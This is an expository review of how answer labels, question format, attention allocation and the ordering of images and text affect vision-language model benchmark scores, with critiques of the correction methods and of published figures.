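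Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5 and B 0.4, but its priors are 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.25 for A and 2 for B, so the answer changes from A to B.

PriDe raised LLaVA-1.5's score in the standard A-OKVQA format from 12.3% to 77.1%, and LLaVA-OneVision's from 42.4% to 91.4%. These gains probably came mainly from eliminating invalid replies rather than from removing a letter preference, because PriDe always picks the label with the highest corrected probability. On HRBench-4K, where replies in the standard format were already valid, it changed five of the seven scores by half a point or less.

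PriDe needs access to probabilities, and a prior estimated from four-option questions doesn't apply to questions with two or three options. It also corrects only a constant preference for certain letters, not answer changes that have no consistent direction. In tests of reordered options, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* found that dividing out the prior reduced the skew towards certain letters but barely changed the flip rate.

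Position-invariant accuracy (PIA) leaves the answers alone and changes the scoring. For M options and N questions,

PIA = (1/M) × sum over options of (Cᵢ / Prᵢ) × (Cᵢ / N)

Here Prᵢ is how often the model chose option i, and Cᵢ is how often that choice was right. A model that picks A too often has a low Cᵢ / Prᵢ for A and gets less credit for its correct As. PIA isn't comparable with ordinary accuracy, since a perfect model scores only 25% when four options are correct equally often. A format that changes how often the model picks each option also changes the PIA.

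The published PIA figures for HRBench-4K seem to contain an error. Qwen2.5-VL scores 39.5%, while the other six models score between 3.4% and 10.7%, even though two of them had higher ordinary accuracy in the same comparison. The 39.5% matches the formula only if the division by four is left out. With the division, the score would be about 9.9%, which would put Qwen2.5-VL third instead of first.

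Length-normalised cloze scoring removes the options from the prompt altogether. The model sees the image and the question, and the researchers calculate how surprising each option's text would be as an answer. The measure is perplexity, which for an answer of n tokens is

perplexity = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(−1/n)

The option with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's answer. If "umbrella" takes two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, its perplexity is 2.5. A one-token "newspaper" with probability 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. Simply multiplying the probabilities would have favoured "newspaper" (0.25 against 0.16) because it is shorter.

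Removing the options from the prompt prevents their labels and punctuation from affecting the score, but it also changes the task, because the model can no longer compare the options. On A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 87.9% to 74.9%, while LLaVA-OneVision's rose to 96.6%, higher than in any format that showed the options.

Rosenthal and colleagues judged each method by how closely its ranking of the models matched their ranking by mean accuracy over all 48 formats. The table shows how many of the seven models each method ranked in exactly the right place, and the rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation.

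| Method | Right places, A-OKVQA | Correlation, A-OKVQA | Right places, HRBench-4K | Correlation, HRBench-4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard format, no correction | 3 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.63 |
| PIA | 2 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.86 |
| PriDe | 2 | 0.86 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Cloze scoring | 0 | 0.57 | 3 | 0.93 |

The paper concludes that none of the methods works, based on how many models are ranked in exactly the right place. That count treats a model that is one place off the same as one that is five places off. The correlations show better results, especially for PriDe.

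The uncorrected scores are also in doubt. In the standard HRBench-4K format, Qwen2.5-VL scores 62.75% in this comparison but 71.25% in the study's full results, and Qwen2-VL's two scores also differ. With the scores from the full results, the standard format would put four models in the correct rank, counting a tie for third, which is more than any correction does.

A deeper problem is that the reference ranking includes the invalid replies. Phi-3.5 ranks sixth on A-OKVQA partly because of its 12 scores of zero. A method that repairs reply-format failures will therefore produce a ranking that differs from the reference, and will score worse in the comparison as a result. Averaging over only the formats with nearly full coverage would give a fairer reference.

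### Does confidence protect an answer?

Rosenthal and colleagues report that changing the format can lower accuracy even on questions the model answers confidently. They sorted questions by the raw score the model gave the correct label in the standard format, and compared the top 20%, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%. For LLaVA-OneVision on V*Bench, changing the format lowered accuracy by about the same amount in all three groups. For Qwen2-VL, accuracy fell most in the top 20%. These results would be unexpected if answers flipped mainly on questions where the top two options were nearly tied.

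Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They showed GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL pictures with two true and two false descriptions, and asked for one true description. They varied the wording, the order of options, the assignment of the labels 0 to 3, and the image's proportions, rotation and noise, with ten variants of each. A model's confidence was the total probability it gave the two true descriptions, averaged over the variants. The effect of a bias was the change in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, between a single prompt and that average. To measure uncertainty about what is true, they treated the two true descriptions as one answer:

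entropy = −P(true) log P(true) − sum over false options of P(i) log P(i)

On both datasets, all six kinds of change affected GPT-4o more when it was less confident. Qwen2-VL mostly followed the same pattern, but shuffling the labels affected it slightly more when it was confident, also on both datasets. This fits the Qwen2-VL result on V*Bench, although the model tested there was much smaller.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measurements. In the first study, the top group starts with almost every question answered correctly, so its accuracy can fall much further than the bottom group's. The second study has the reverse problem. If the average probability over ten variants is close to 1, the probability in nearly every variant must also be close to 1, so the entropy can't change much.

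Reply-format failures could also produce equal losses in all three groups, because a model that copies the bracket loses the point however sure it is of the answer. A high score for the correct label doesn't show how close the second-highest score was. A better test would measure the gap between the top two labels in a separate run and count changed answers only among valid replies. For now, high confidence seems to make a model somewhat less likely to change its answer, but no less likely to have its reply rejected.

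### Newer models and published scores

In two model families, the newer version scored higher on formats where the older one had done poorly. Qwen2.5-VL scored 88.0% on A-OKVQA with lowercase letters in double brackets on separate lines, about twice Qwen2-VL's score. Phi-4 scored about 82% with numbers, where Phi-3.5 had scored zero, but it was less reliable than Phi-3.5 with Roman numerals.

Changes in labels can affect larger models too. On one of the datasets that Liu and colleagues used, GPT-4o averaged 83.6% with shuffled labels and 85.8% to 87.5% with the other five kinds of change. Labels in the order 2, 0, 3, 1 are more unusual than any in the 48 formats, so ordinary changes of punctuation may well matter less. Neither study covers the strongest models of 2026, and it is still unclear how much those models depend on labels and punctuation.

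A model with stable accuracy can also prefer some labels over others. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was one of the two steadiest models in the 48 formats, but *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* found that it favoured certain labels and positions in every format tested, and that its accuracy dropped significantly with number labels.

For new benchmarks, Rosenthal and colleagues recommend open-ended questions, which have no option labels, though changing the type of question has its own effects. Models can still lose points on open-ended questions by replying in the wrong format. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The model scored 25.8% with one prompt wording and 86.8% with another. The first wording drew long replies that the scoring didn't accept. The same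 model had given valid replies to nearly all the multiple-choice questions.

Another approach is to keep the answer options but use labels that carry less meaning. *ABCD* (2026) gave every option the same mark, such as a dash or an X. Its results suggest that X can introduce its own bias, since people often use it for wrong or unknown answers.

Averaging over formats takes more model calls but can also show which answers to distrust. Liu and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o's uncertainty was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a right one. On one dataset, it was higher 74.9% of the time with a single prompt and 74.1% with that prompt repeated ten times. Using ten prompts with shuffled labels raised this to 76.7%, and adding reworded and reordered prompts, for 30 in all, raised it to 81.2%.

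## Open, yes/no and multiple-choice versions of one question

Removing the answer options altogether, or replacing them with one answer to confirm or reject, changes a question more than new labels or punctuation do. Fan and colleagues studied such changes in *Tinted Frames*, mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One of their photographs shows a tap, and GPT-5.1 rewrote the original open question in two other forms:

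| Version | Question | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Open | On which side is the tap? | left |
| Yes/no | Is the tap on the right? | no |
| Multiple choice | The open question in almost the same words, with the options A. left, B. right, C. center and D. both sides | A |

All three versions depend on the same fact about the picture, but they are not equally hard. In the yes/no version, the model only has to reject "right", and random replies would be correct half the time. A model that can name the side unaided should be able to answer the other two easily.

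### Right once, then wrong

Fan and colleagues took open questions from GQA, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, and from SeedBench, a multiple-choice benchmark whose options they removed. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and gave it the same questions in the other forms. The inconsistency rate is

inconsistency = (right in open form, wrong in the other form) / (right in open form)

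The rate is the share of questions a model answers correctly in open form but gets wrong in yes/no form. For example, a model that answers 600 open questions correctly and misses 90 of them as yes/no questions has a rate of 15%. Several models exceeded 15% on GQA. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 26% on GQA and 38% on SeedBench. The rates were highest for counting and spatial relations.

Part of any such rate comes from selecting questions that the model got right once. Suppose a model always answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a 50% chance on each of the other 400. It will get about 800 right the first time. If it then answers those 800 again in the same form, it will miss about 100 of them, or 12.5%. Asking the open question twice would measure this effect, but Fan and colleagues report no baseline of this kind.

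The result would depend on how the model chooses its tokens. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) had the models always choose the most likely token and reran a sample of inputs that had passed. Only 0.27% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers and 0.64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's changed from right to wrong. Random sampling makes answers far less stable. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL had an exact repeatability of 41.9% over five sampled runs. Some reasoning models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy differed by 7 points between the best and worst of five identical runs, but that is only three of the 43 videos.

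A rerun rate near zero can also be too low a baseline. A model that always takes the most likely token will repeat a lucky answer every time, even if another token was almost as likely. Asking the open question in slightly different words would be a fairer comparison. Wan and Wang's main experiment comes close to this. They made small edits that didn't change what the question asked, such as blurring the picture or adding typing errors to the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 71.5% to an average of 69.4%, so at least 2.9% of its right answers must have become wrong under an average edit. The true share is probably higher, because some wrong answers will have become right.

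Fan and colleagues' rates are several times higher than that minimum, so selection probably doesn't explain most of the inconsistency. But many correct answers become wrong when the input is edited. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered roughly 1,072 questions correctly in Wan and Wang's test, and only 540 of those answers stayed correct under all 40 edits.

### Are the versions equivalent?

GPT-5.1 rewrote the questions, and any errors it made would also raise the inconsistency rate. Fan and colleagues had people check 100 questions for each type of conversion. Of the open questions converted to yes/no, 96.5% had the correct answer marked and 96.9% were still about the same object or region. Of those converted to multiple choice, 94.8% had the correct answer marked and 95.7% had a single best option.

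If no version had both kinds of fault, up to 6.6% of the yes/no versions and 9.5% of the multiple-choice versions were faulty. In the worst case, every faulty version would count as an inconsistency. An inconsistency rate just over 15% could then be badly inflated, but a rate of 26% would still indicate a large effect after allowing for the faults. SeedBench's multiple-choice versions avoid most of this problem because they use the benchmark's own options.

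The published examples show how hard it is to make the versions match. One "open" question asks whether a black umbrella is closed or open, so it names both possible answers. For a cup on the right of a picture, the multiple-choice options include "on the right" and "in the foreground", which could both be true.

The correct answer is "yes" for some of the yes/no versions and "no" for others, so a model that tends to answer "no" would fail mainly on the versions where "yes" is correct. Reporting results for the two groups separately would reveal this tendency.

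*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) used a related check, asking two opposite yes/no questions about each image in a set based on classic visual illusions. GPT-5 gave opposite answers, as it should, for 92.3% of the pairs, but both answers were wrong for 31.1% of all pairs.

### Does the open form give better answers?

The inconsistency rate counts lost answers but not gained ones, so it can't show that open questions produce better answers overall.

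An older benchmark suggests the reverse. In *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) asked about one fact in each of 1,000 images, using a true/false, a multiple-choice and a short-answer question. Accuracy generally fell as the number of possible answers grew. The table gives percentages for the perception questions, the easiest of three groups.

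| Model | True/false | Multiple choice | Short answer | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 79.4 | 64.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 86.4 | 80.7 | 65.4 | 56.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.3 | 56.8 | 44.3 | 28.3 |

These figures give a rough version of Fan and colleagues' measure. GPT-4o gave the right short answer for 64.4% of the facts and was right in all three forms for 55.0%. So it failed in at least one other form on 9.4 / 64.4, or about 15%, of the facts it had right as short answers. Starting from its correct true/false answers instead gives a failure rate of 38%. The starting form tends to look more reliable when it is the harder one.

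Guessing explains some of the higher scores in the restricted forms. A standard correction is

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for chance (50% for true/false and 25% for multiple choice), GPT-4o scores 78.4% on true/false, 72.5% on multiple choice and 64.4% on short answers, so the gap between formats narrows but their order stays the same. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 58.6%, 42.4% and 44.3%, so it no longer does better on multiple choice than on short answers. The scoring also compares short answers with the expected text character by character, so it may reject some correct answers that are worded differently.

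*V-FAT* (2026), which tests how far text pulls models away from the visual evidence, helps reconcile the two findings. Models followed the picture in 59.0% of multiple-choice replies and 49.5% of open ones. But they also made more errors due to prior knowledge or misleading text in multiple choice, 31.9% against 17.1%. The open form had many more errors of other kinds, such as replies that drifted off the question. When these other errors are excluded, models followed the picture in 65% of multiple-choice replies and 74% of open ones. Options may thus keep a model on the question while also making it more likely to choose a wrong answer that fits its prior knowledge or the misleading text.

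Scoring rules can make yes/no questions look harder than they are. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) turned each four-choice question about a bird into four separate yes/no statements, and accuracy on the most specific category dropped by about 13%. To get a question right, the model had to accept the correct statement and reject the other three. If it judged each statement correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get only 66% of the questions right.

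### Attention rollout and visual energy

Fan and colleagues propose that yes/no and multiple-choice questions make the model draw less information from the relevant part of the image. To test this, they needed to estimate how much each part of the image contributes to the answer.

In every layer of the language model, each token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. Attention weights set the proportions and add up to 1. After a few layers, each vector already contains a mixture from many tokens, so the weights in one layer are an unreliable guide to where the information came from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout, which follows the mixing through all the layers:

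Â_ℓ = ½ A_ℓ + ½ I

R = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1

Here A_ℓ is the matrix of attention weights in layer ℓ, averaged over the layer's attention heads. The identity matrix I represents the part of each vector that passes through the layer unchanged. R gives the estimated contribution of each original token to each final one.

In a model with two layers, one image token and one answer token, the answer token might put 20% of its attention on the image token in the first layer and 40% in the second, with the rest on itself. Averaging with the identity matrix halves these to 10% and 20%. The answer token's own share is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so rollout attributes the remaining 28% to the image.

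Visual energy is the sum of the rollout values over all image tokens. Box attention counts only the patches inside a rectangle around the object the question is about. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, box attention was 19% with open questions and about 12% to 13% with yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Visual energy was also lower with those two forms, and the forms differed mainly in layers 12 to 22.

In the proposed explanation, a yes/no or multiple-choice wording first reduces the model's attention to the image in these layers. The remaining attention then shifts from the target to uninformative tokens. With less information about the target, the model makes more mistakes, especially when the answer depends on a small detail or an exact location.

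The first step doesn't hold for every model. Gemma 3 sometimes had higher visual energy with yes/no questions than with open ones, although its box attention followed the same pattern as Qwen's. The location of the attention is therefore a better candidate for a shared mechanism than the amount the image receives.

### Restoring the attention

The change in wording could cause both the lower attention and the additional errors, without one causing the other. Fan and colleagues therefore changed the attention directly and kept the yes/no or multiple-choice question the same.

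One intervention restores the total attention on the image to its level for the open question. It multiplies the attention weights on all image tokens by the same factor in every layer and head, then reduces the other weights so that all the weights still sum to 1. If visual energy is 0.30 for the open question and 0.20 for the yes/no version, the factor is 1.5. The other intervention raises the weights inside the target's box and keeps the total for the image constant. The table gives the gains in percentage points on GQA and on V*, a benchmark about small details in high-resolution pictures.

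| What they restored | V*, yes/no | V*, multiple choice | GQA, yes/no | GQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total attention to the image | +2.7 | +1.6 | about +0.2 | about +0.2 |
| Attention inside the box | +2.0 | +2.9 | about +1.3 | about +1.3 |

The V* set has 300 questions, so the gains on it are only five to nine answers. A net gain of eight would be significant under McNemar's test only if no more than 16 answers had changed. But accuracy rose steadily as the multiplier moved attention closer to the level for open questions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The GQA set has 10,000 questions, so a gain of 1.3 points is about 130 answers and would be significant even if 4,000 answers had changed.

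There is good evidence that moving attention to the target improves accuracy, but the improvement is small. Fan and colleagues call misallocated attention the principal cause of the lower accuracy and the inconsistency. If a model gets 60 of 100 open questions right and has an inconsistency rate of 15%, it loses 9 questions (15% of 60), and a gain of 1.3 points would recover about a seventh of them. The interventions are crude, and a better one might recover more, but these results don't show that misallocated attention is the principal cause.

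Box steering also gives the model new information, because the boxes come from human annotations and raising the weights inside them effectively points it to the right place. That hint might help with open questions too. Applying the same multiplier to the open version would show how much of the gain comes from repairing the format effect and how much from the hint. Restoring total attention gives no such hint, but it hardly helped on GQA.

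Other work also suggests that attending to the right part of an image does not guarantee a correct answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions for which people had marked the evidence in the image. The deeper layers of several VLMs attended more to that evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Similarly, Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the altered details of logos and animals while giving the familiar, wrong count. Both findings are compatible with Fan and colleagues' measurements, because a model can attend more to the target than to the rest of the image in every version of a question and still attend to it less in the yes/no version. But the two findings imply that many errors arise after the model has attended to the evidence.

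Attention rollout has weaknesses as an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods for explaining model outputs, notes that quite different attention patterns can produce the same prediction. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also ignores which answer the model favours. When *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to a model that generates text, the last two image patches received implausibly high values, perhaps because tokens in such models can attend only to earlier ones. Such an artefact would affect all three versions of a question, so the differences between them are more reliable than any single percentage, though the steering results are stronger evidence than either.

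### Learned tokens

Steering needs an open version of each question, and box steering also needs an annotated box. Fan and colleagues therefore train a few extra tokens that have a similar effect. These "soft tokens" are vectors that the model receives as if they were words, though they need not match any real word. Eight of them go between the question and the instruction about the form of the reply, with one set for yes/no questions and another for multiple choice. The model's own weights stay fixed, so training adjusts only about 57,000 numbers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

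The training data were 10,000 image questions, which another language model rewrote in all three forms. For each one, training reduces

loss = answer loss + 5 × (difference in visual energy + difference in distribution over the image)

The answer loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The two differences compare the rollout for the yes/no or multiple-choice version with the rollout for the open version, which serves as the target. Because the model can also get the open version wrong, questions get more weight when the model is confident in the correct answer.

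Inconsistency on GQA generally fell across the five models tested. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SeedBench, inconsistency fell by 20% on questions about interactions and by 15% on counting. Accuracy on other benchmarks changed less, measured in percentage points.

| Model | RealWorldQA | MMMU-Pro | HallusionBench | POPE | HRBench8k | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.00 | +0.17 | +1.58 | +0.35 | +1.25 | +1.29 |
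| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.00 | −0.81 | +3.79 | −1.28 | +0.63 | +3.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | −0.46 | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.50 | +0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +2.74 | +0.05 | −2.73 | +0.97 | 0.00 | +2.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.14 | +0.17 | +1.26 | +0.15 | −0.13 | +2.15 |

HallusionBench and POPE test for hallucination with yes/no questions, and the other four are multiple-choice tests. All five models improved on MME, another yes/no benchmark, which has its own points scale. The average gain is largest on V*, as the attention explanation would predict for a test of small details. However, the V* scores are all multiples of 1/233, so the gains there are between one and seven questions.

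Extra training on questions and answers could improve scores even if attention didn't change. To test this, Fan and colleagues retrained the tokens for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the attention part of the loss. The model's average score across RealWorldQA, MMMU-Pro, POPE and V* was 62.45% with no tokens, 62.61% with this reduced training and 64.03% with the full method. They conclude that realigning attention is the main source of the gain.

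That conclusion depends heavily on using eight tokens. With the full loss but 4, 12 or 16 tokens, the averages were 62.39%, 62.90% and 62.72%, hardly different from the result without the attention loss. Placing the eight tokens before the question lowered the RealWorldQA score from 63.70% to 61.64%, while placing them between the question and the instruction raised it to 66.44%. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used to report the gains, which tends to favour settings that did well by chance. The average also leaves out HallusionBench, where the tuned model did worse. Including it cuts the gain from 1.58 points to 0.72.

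*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) trains a model on images that are each paired with two logically equivalent questions, and rewards it for consistent answers as well as correct ones.

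## The order and position of images and text

A user can place a photograph before or after a question about it. The words and pixels are the same in both cases, so only the order can explain a systematic change in the answers. Position can also vary within a long input that contains many passages and images, and within a single picture, where an object can appear on the left or the right.

### Image first or image last

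*Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Gan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on eight benchmarks, with the images either before or after all the text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | 3B, image first | 3B, image last | 7B, image first | 7B, image last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 56.4 | 41.0 | 62.4 | 45.8 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 78.7 | 64.2 | 82.8 | 65.2 |
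| MMBench | 77.7 | 64.9 | 83.2 | 72.9 |
| ScienceQA-IMG | 80.1 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 75.5 |
| MuirBench (several images) | 36.9 | 40.4 | 45.4 | 45.2 |
| Mean of all eight | 56.6 | 48.5 | 62.2 | 53.4 |

Putting the image last lowered scores by 8 to 9 points on average. On MuirBench, however, the smaller model did better with the images last, and the larger model's score hardly changed.

Idefics2, an older open model, fell from 75.1% to 29.5% on MMBench and from 30.2% to 17.3% on MMStar. Random guessing among MMStar's four options would score about 25%, so part of the drop on MMStar is probably due to the model not replying in the expected format.

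Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, avoided such failures by comparing only the probabilities that a model gave to the option letters. Zhang tested seven open models on six datasets, keeping the answer options in the same order. Moving the image from first to last changed 41.0% of answers and lowered mean accuracy from 70.8% to 52.2%. Random sampling did not cause these changes, because the most likely letter was always taken as the answer.

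Accuracy alone would have hidden some of the effect of order. On EuroSAT, a satellite image classification dataset, the four Qwen models averaged 47.9% accuracy with the image first and 48.5% with it last, yet 34.4% of their answers changed.

The three other models changed 58.9% of their answers across all datasets, about twice the 27.6% for Qwen. Two of the three are LLaVA models, whose standard format always puts the image first, so Zhang had to insert the image tokens by hand. Their losses may be partly due to an input format their developers never intended.

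### The dip in the middle

Gan and colleagues also moved the image through the text in steps of a tenth. For a text of L tokens x₁ to x_L, image tokens v and a relative position r between 0 and 1, the input is

z(r) = [x₁, …, x_⌊rL⌋, v, x_⌊rL⌋₊₁, …, x_L]

The paper's graphs for four models show a U-shaped curve. Accuracy is highest when the image comes first, lower when it comes last and lowest in between. The paper compares this to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models neglect information from the middle of a long text.

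The graphs are the only good evidence for the dip. In the paper's table for r = 0.5, the uncorrected scores match the image-last scores to the second decimal for both models on all seven benchmarks, so they are almost certainly the wrong numbers. The formula splits the text at a token count, which can put the image in the middle of a sentence or between two answer options, and this interruption could cause some of the dip.

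In the main test, Zhang placed the image at natural boundaries in the prompt and found no dip in accuracy in the middle. Average accuracy was 70.8% with the image before everything, 70.9% with it between the instruction and the question, 67.4% between the question and the options, and 52.2% at the end. Zhang also read the answers differently from Gan and colleagues, so placing the image at boundaries may not fully explain why the results differ.

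### Causal attention and training

The language model in most VLMs uses causal attention, which means that a token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) writes this as a mask:

C(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise

The model adds the mask to its attention scores, and a score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero. Token i therefore receives no information from any later token j.

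A causal mask lets each token draw only on earlier tokens, so information can flow between the image and the question in only one direction, whichever order the user chooses (*Replay Before You Reply*, 2026). If the image comes first, the question can draw on the image, but the image's tokens cannot draw on the question. The answer comes after both and can draw on either directly, so the mask alone doesn't show which order should work better.

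*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B was more accurate on NaturalBench when the question came after the image. Accuracy was 35.1% with the question last and 27.0% with the question first, counting a group of related questions only if every answer was right. It was lower with the question first even though the model then processed the image with the question in mind, which shifted the image tokens towards concepts in the question.

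When the question came first, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" every time on the yes/no benchmark POPE, and its accuracy was 50.0% instead of 87.1%.

To test how the answer depends on the question and the image, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to one or the other in every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy on 250 yes/no questions.

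| Blocked connection | Image first | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to question | −5.6 | +0.4 |
| Answer to image | 0.0 | −9.6 |

With the image first, the model could answer without direct access to the picture from the answer position, presumably because the question's tokens had already gathered the relevant information. With the question first, those tokens contained nothing from the picture, so the answer depended on the image tokens. This fits the causal explanation well. But before any blocking, the two orders scored almost the same on these 250 questions (58.8% and 57.6%). The experiment shows that order changes the route the information takes, but not that the route explains the much larger gap on NaturalBench.

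Causal attention can't be enough on its own to cause a gap between the orders, because Gemma-3-27B had no significant gap even though a question placed before the image can't attend to it in that model either. The reason might be that Gemma lets image tokens attend to each other in both directions, or that it was the largest model tested.

Training is the other likely cause. Developers usually recommend putting the image first, and Gan and colleagues note that most training data follows that order. Abhinandan and colleagues found some support for this when they gave Qwen3-VL-8B both the image and the question twice. The model scored 37.4% on NaturalBench when the inputs alternated starting with the image, and 35.4% when they started with the question. Adding another copy of the question at the end of the question-first version didn't help.

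Fine-tuning on data that mixes text and images had little effect in Gan and colleagues' tests. The 3B model's image-last accuracy changed by between −5.7 and +5.9 points, depending on the benchmark. A short round of fine-tuning may be too little to undo the original training, so this result doesn't rule out training as a cause. Training one model from the start on both orders would be a better test.

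Order can also affect which source a model follows when the text and the image disagree. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave Phi-3.5 a picture and a written description that led to different answers. Putting the description before the picture made the model follow the text more often, whether the description was accurate, false or irrelevant.

This does not necessarily conflict with the blocking experiment, in which text placed first had less direct influence on the answer, because that text was a question, while Deng and colleagues moved a description. Image tokens may incorporate a description's claims when the description comes before them, but neither study tests this.

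### Decoding with both orders

Gan and colleagues propose a remedy called dual-order contrastive decoding (DOCD). It runs the model on the image-last input and on an image-first copy at the same time. At each step it takes the 16 most likely next tokens from the image-last run and scores each candidate w:

score(w) = (1 − β) log P_last(w) + β log P_first(w)

The candidate with the highest score becomes the next token in both runs. The weight β is normally 0.5. Suppose the image-last run gives A a probability of 0.5 and B 0.4, while the image-first run gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A then scores −1.50 and B scores −0.57, so the answer changes from A to B.

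DOCD raised mean image-last accuracy over the eight benchmarks from 48.5% to 58.1% for the 3B model and from 53.4% to 62.9% for the 7B model. Both are slightly above the image-first means of 56.6% and 62.2%.

That small advantage over image-first input is uncertain. The 3B model's DOCD score on RealWorldQA is 63.40% in the main results and 61.05% in a later comparison in the same paper, so differences of a point or two may not be reliable. Zhang applied the same scoring rule to option letters and got 68.0% with β = 0.5, below the 70.8% for putting the image first.

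The method also needs an image-first copy of the input, and software that can make this copy could usually send it to the model instead, with about half the computation. For images in the middle of the text, Gan and colleagues set β to 1.0. This removes the image-last term, which here would come from the input with the image in the middle. The image-first run alone then ranks the candidates, so the results come close to image-first accuracy, as expected.

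In Abhinandan and colleagues' tests, repeating the question after the image lengthened the prompt by only about 1% and raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on NaturalBench from 27.0% to 35.0%, nearly the same as with the question only at the end. It worked less well for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also needed a second copy of the image. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found higher accuracy with the image first, but instead of changing the prompt, it adapts the model with extra training that doesn't require known correct answers.

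### Place within a long input

A model may also use the same passage or picture differently depending on where it comes in a longer input. In *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, Wu and Albreiki (2026) studied this effect in CLIP and related models. These models turn images and captions into vectors rather than writing answers, and a search system can use the vectors to find the image that best matches a caption.

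Informative words often come early in a caption, so a model could have good reason to favour the beginning. To separate the effect of position from that of content, Wu and Albreiki divided each caption into six segments, kept one and replaced the rest with padding. They put that segment in each of the six positions and measured how often the right image came first in the search results.

Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer captions, had a success rate of 58.1% when the opening segment was at the beginning and 27.8% when it was at the end. The success rate of TULIP, which encodes position differently, fell from 66% to 6.5% when the segment moved only from the first position to the third. Training Long-CLIP on captions with shuffled sentences reduced its drop between beginning and end from 30.3 points to 19.9. The usual order of information in captions therefore seems to explain only part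 of the bias.

They did the same with pictures cut into seven segments. Long-CLIP favoured the first and last positions for five of the seven segments, even though the centre of a picture usually holds the most useful content. A ResNet-50 classifier trained only on images had no clear position bias, while the ResNet-50 trained as part of CLIP did. Training on pairs of images and captions may therefore create or strengthen the bias.

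Only some of this is relevant to VLMs. Many VLMs contain a CLIP image encoder, but they process text with a language model, so the large caption effects may not occur in them. A caption that is mostly padding is also very unlike a real document.

Tests with several whole images are closer to ordinary use. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) shuffled the images in each question, and the accuracy of OpenFlamingo, an early open model, ranged from 30% to 38% on one benchmark. *OMHBench* (2025) gave Gemini 3 Flash three kinds of input in all six orders and reported a spread of up to 12.5 points.

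In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models, including several of the strongest from the first half of 2026. They gave each model every question in six orders and counted the questions on which its answer changed at least once.

| Model | Reordered images | Reordered text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 26% |
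| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-27B | 26% | 38% |

Shuffling the images changes the meaning of a question that mentions "the second image". Paruchuri and colleagues removed such questions from the image test, which eliminated 52 of the 70 items from one of their two datasets. Without this check, researchers could mistake a correct change in the model's answer for bias.

They also estimated the noise by repeating one order six times, but only for two Gemini models and not for the mixed sequences of text and images. In the Gemini tests, reordering image sets caused clearly more flips than repeating the same order. It is therefore unknown how much of the 24% to 38% for mixed sequences comes from noise.

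### Left and right in one picture

In *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made 100 pictures, 50 that each joined photographs of two different objects side by side and a mirrored version of each. When asked to "Describe the image", Qwen2.5-VL-7B and AIN, a model fine-tuned for Arabic, each began with the left side 97% of the time.

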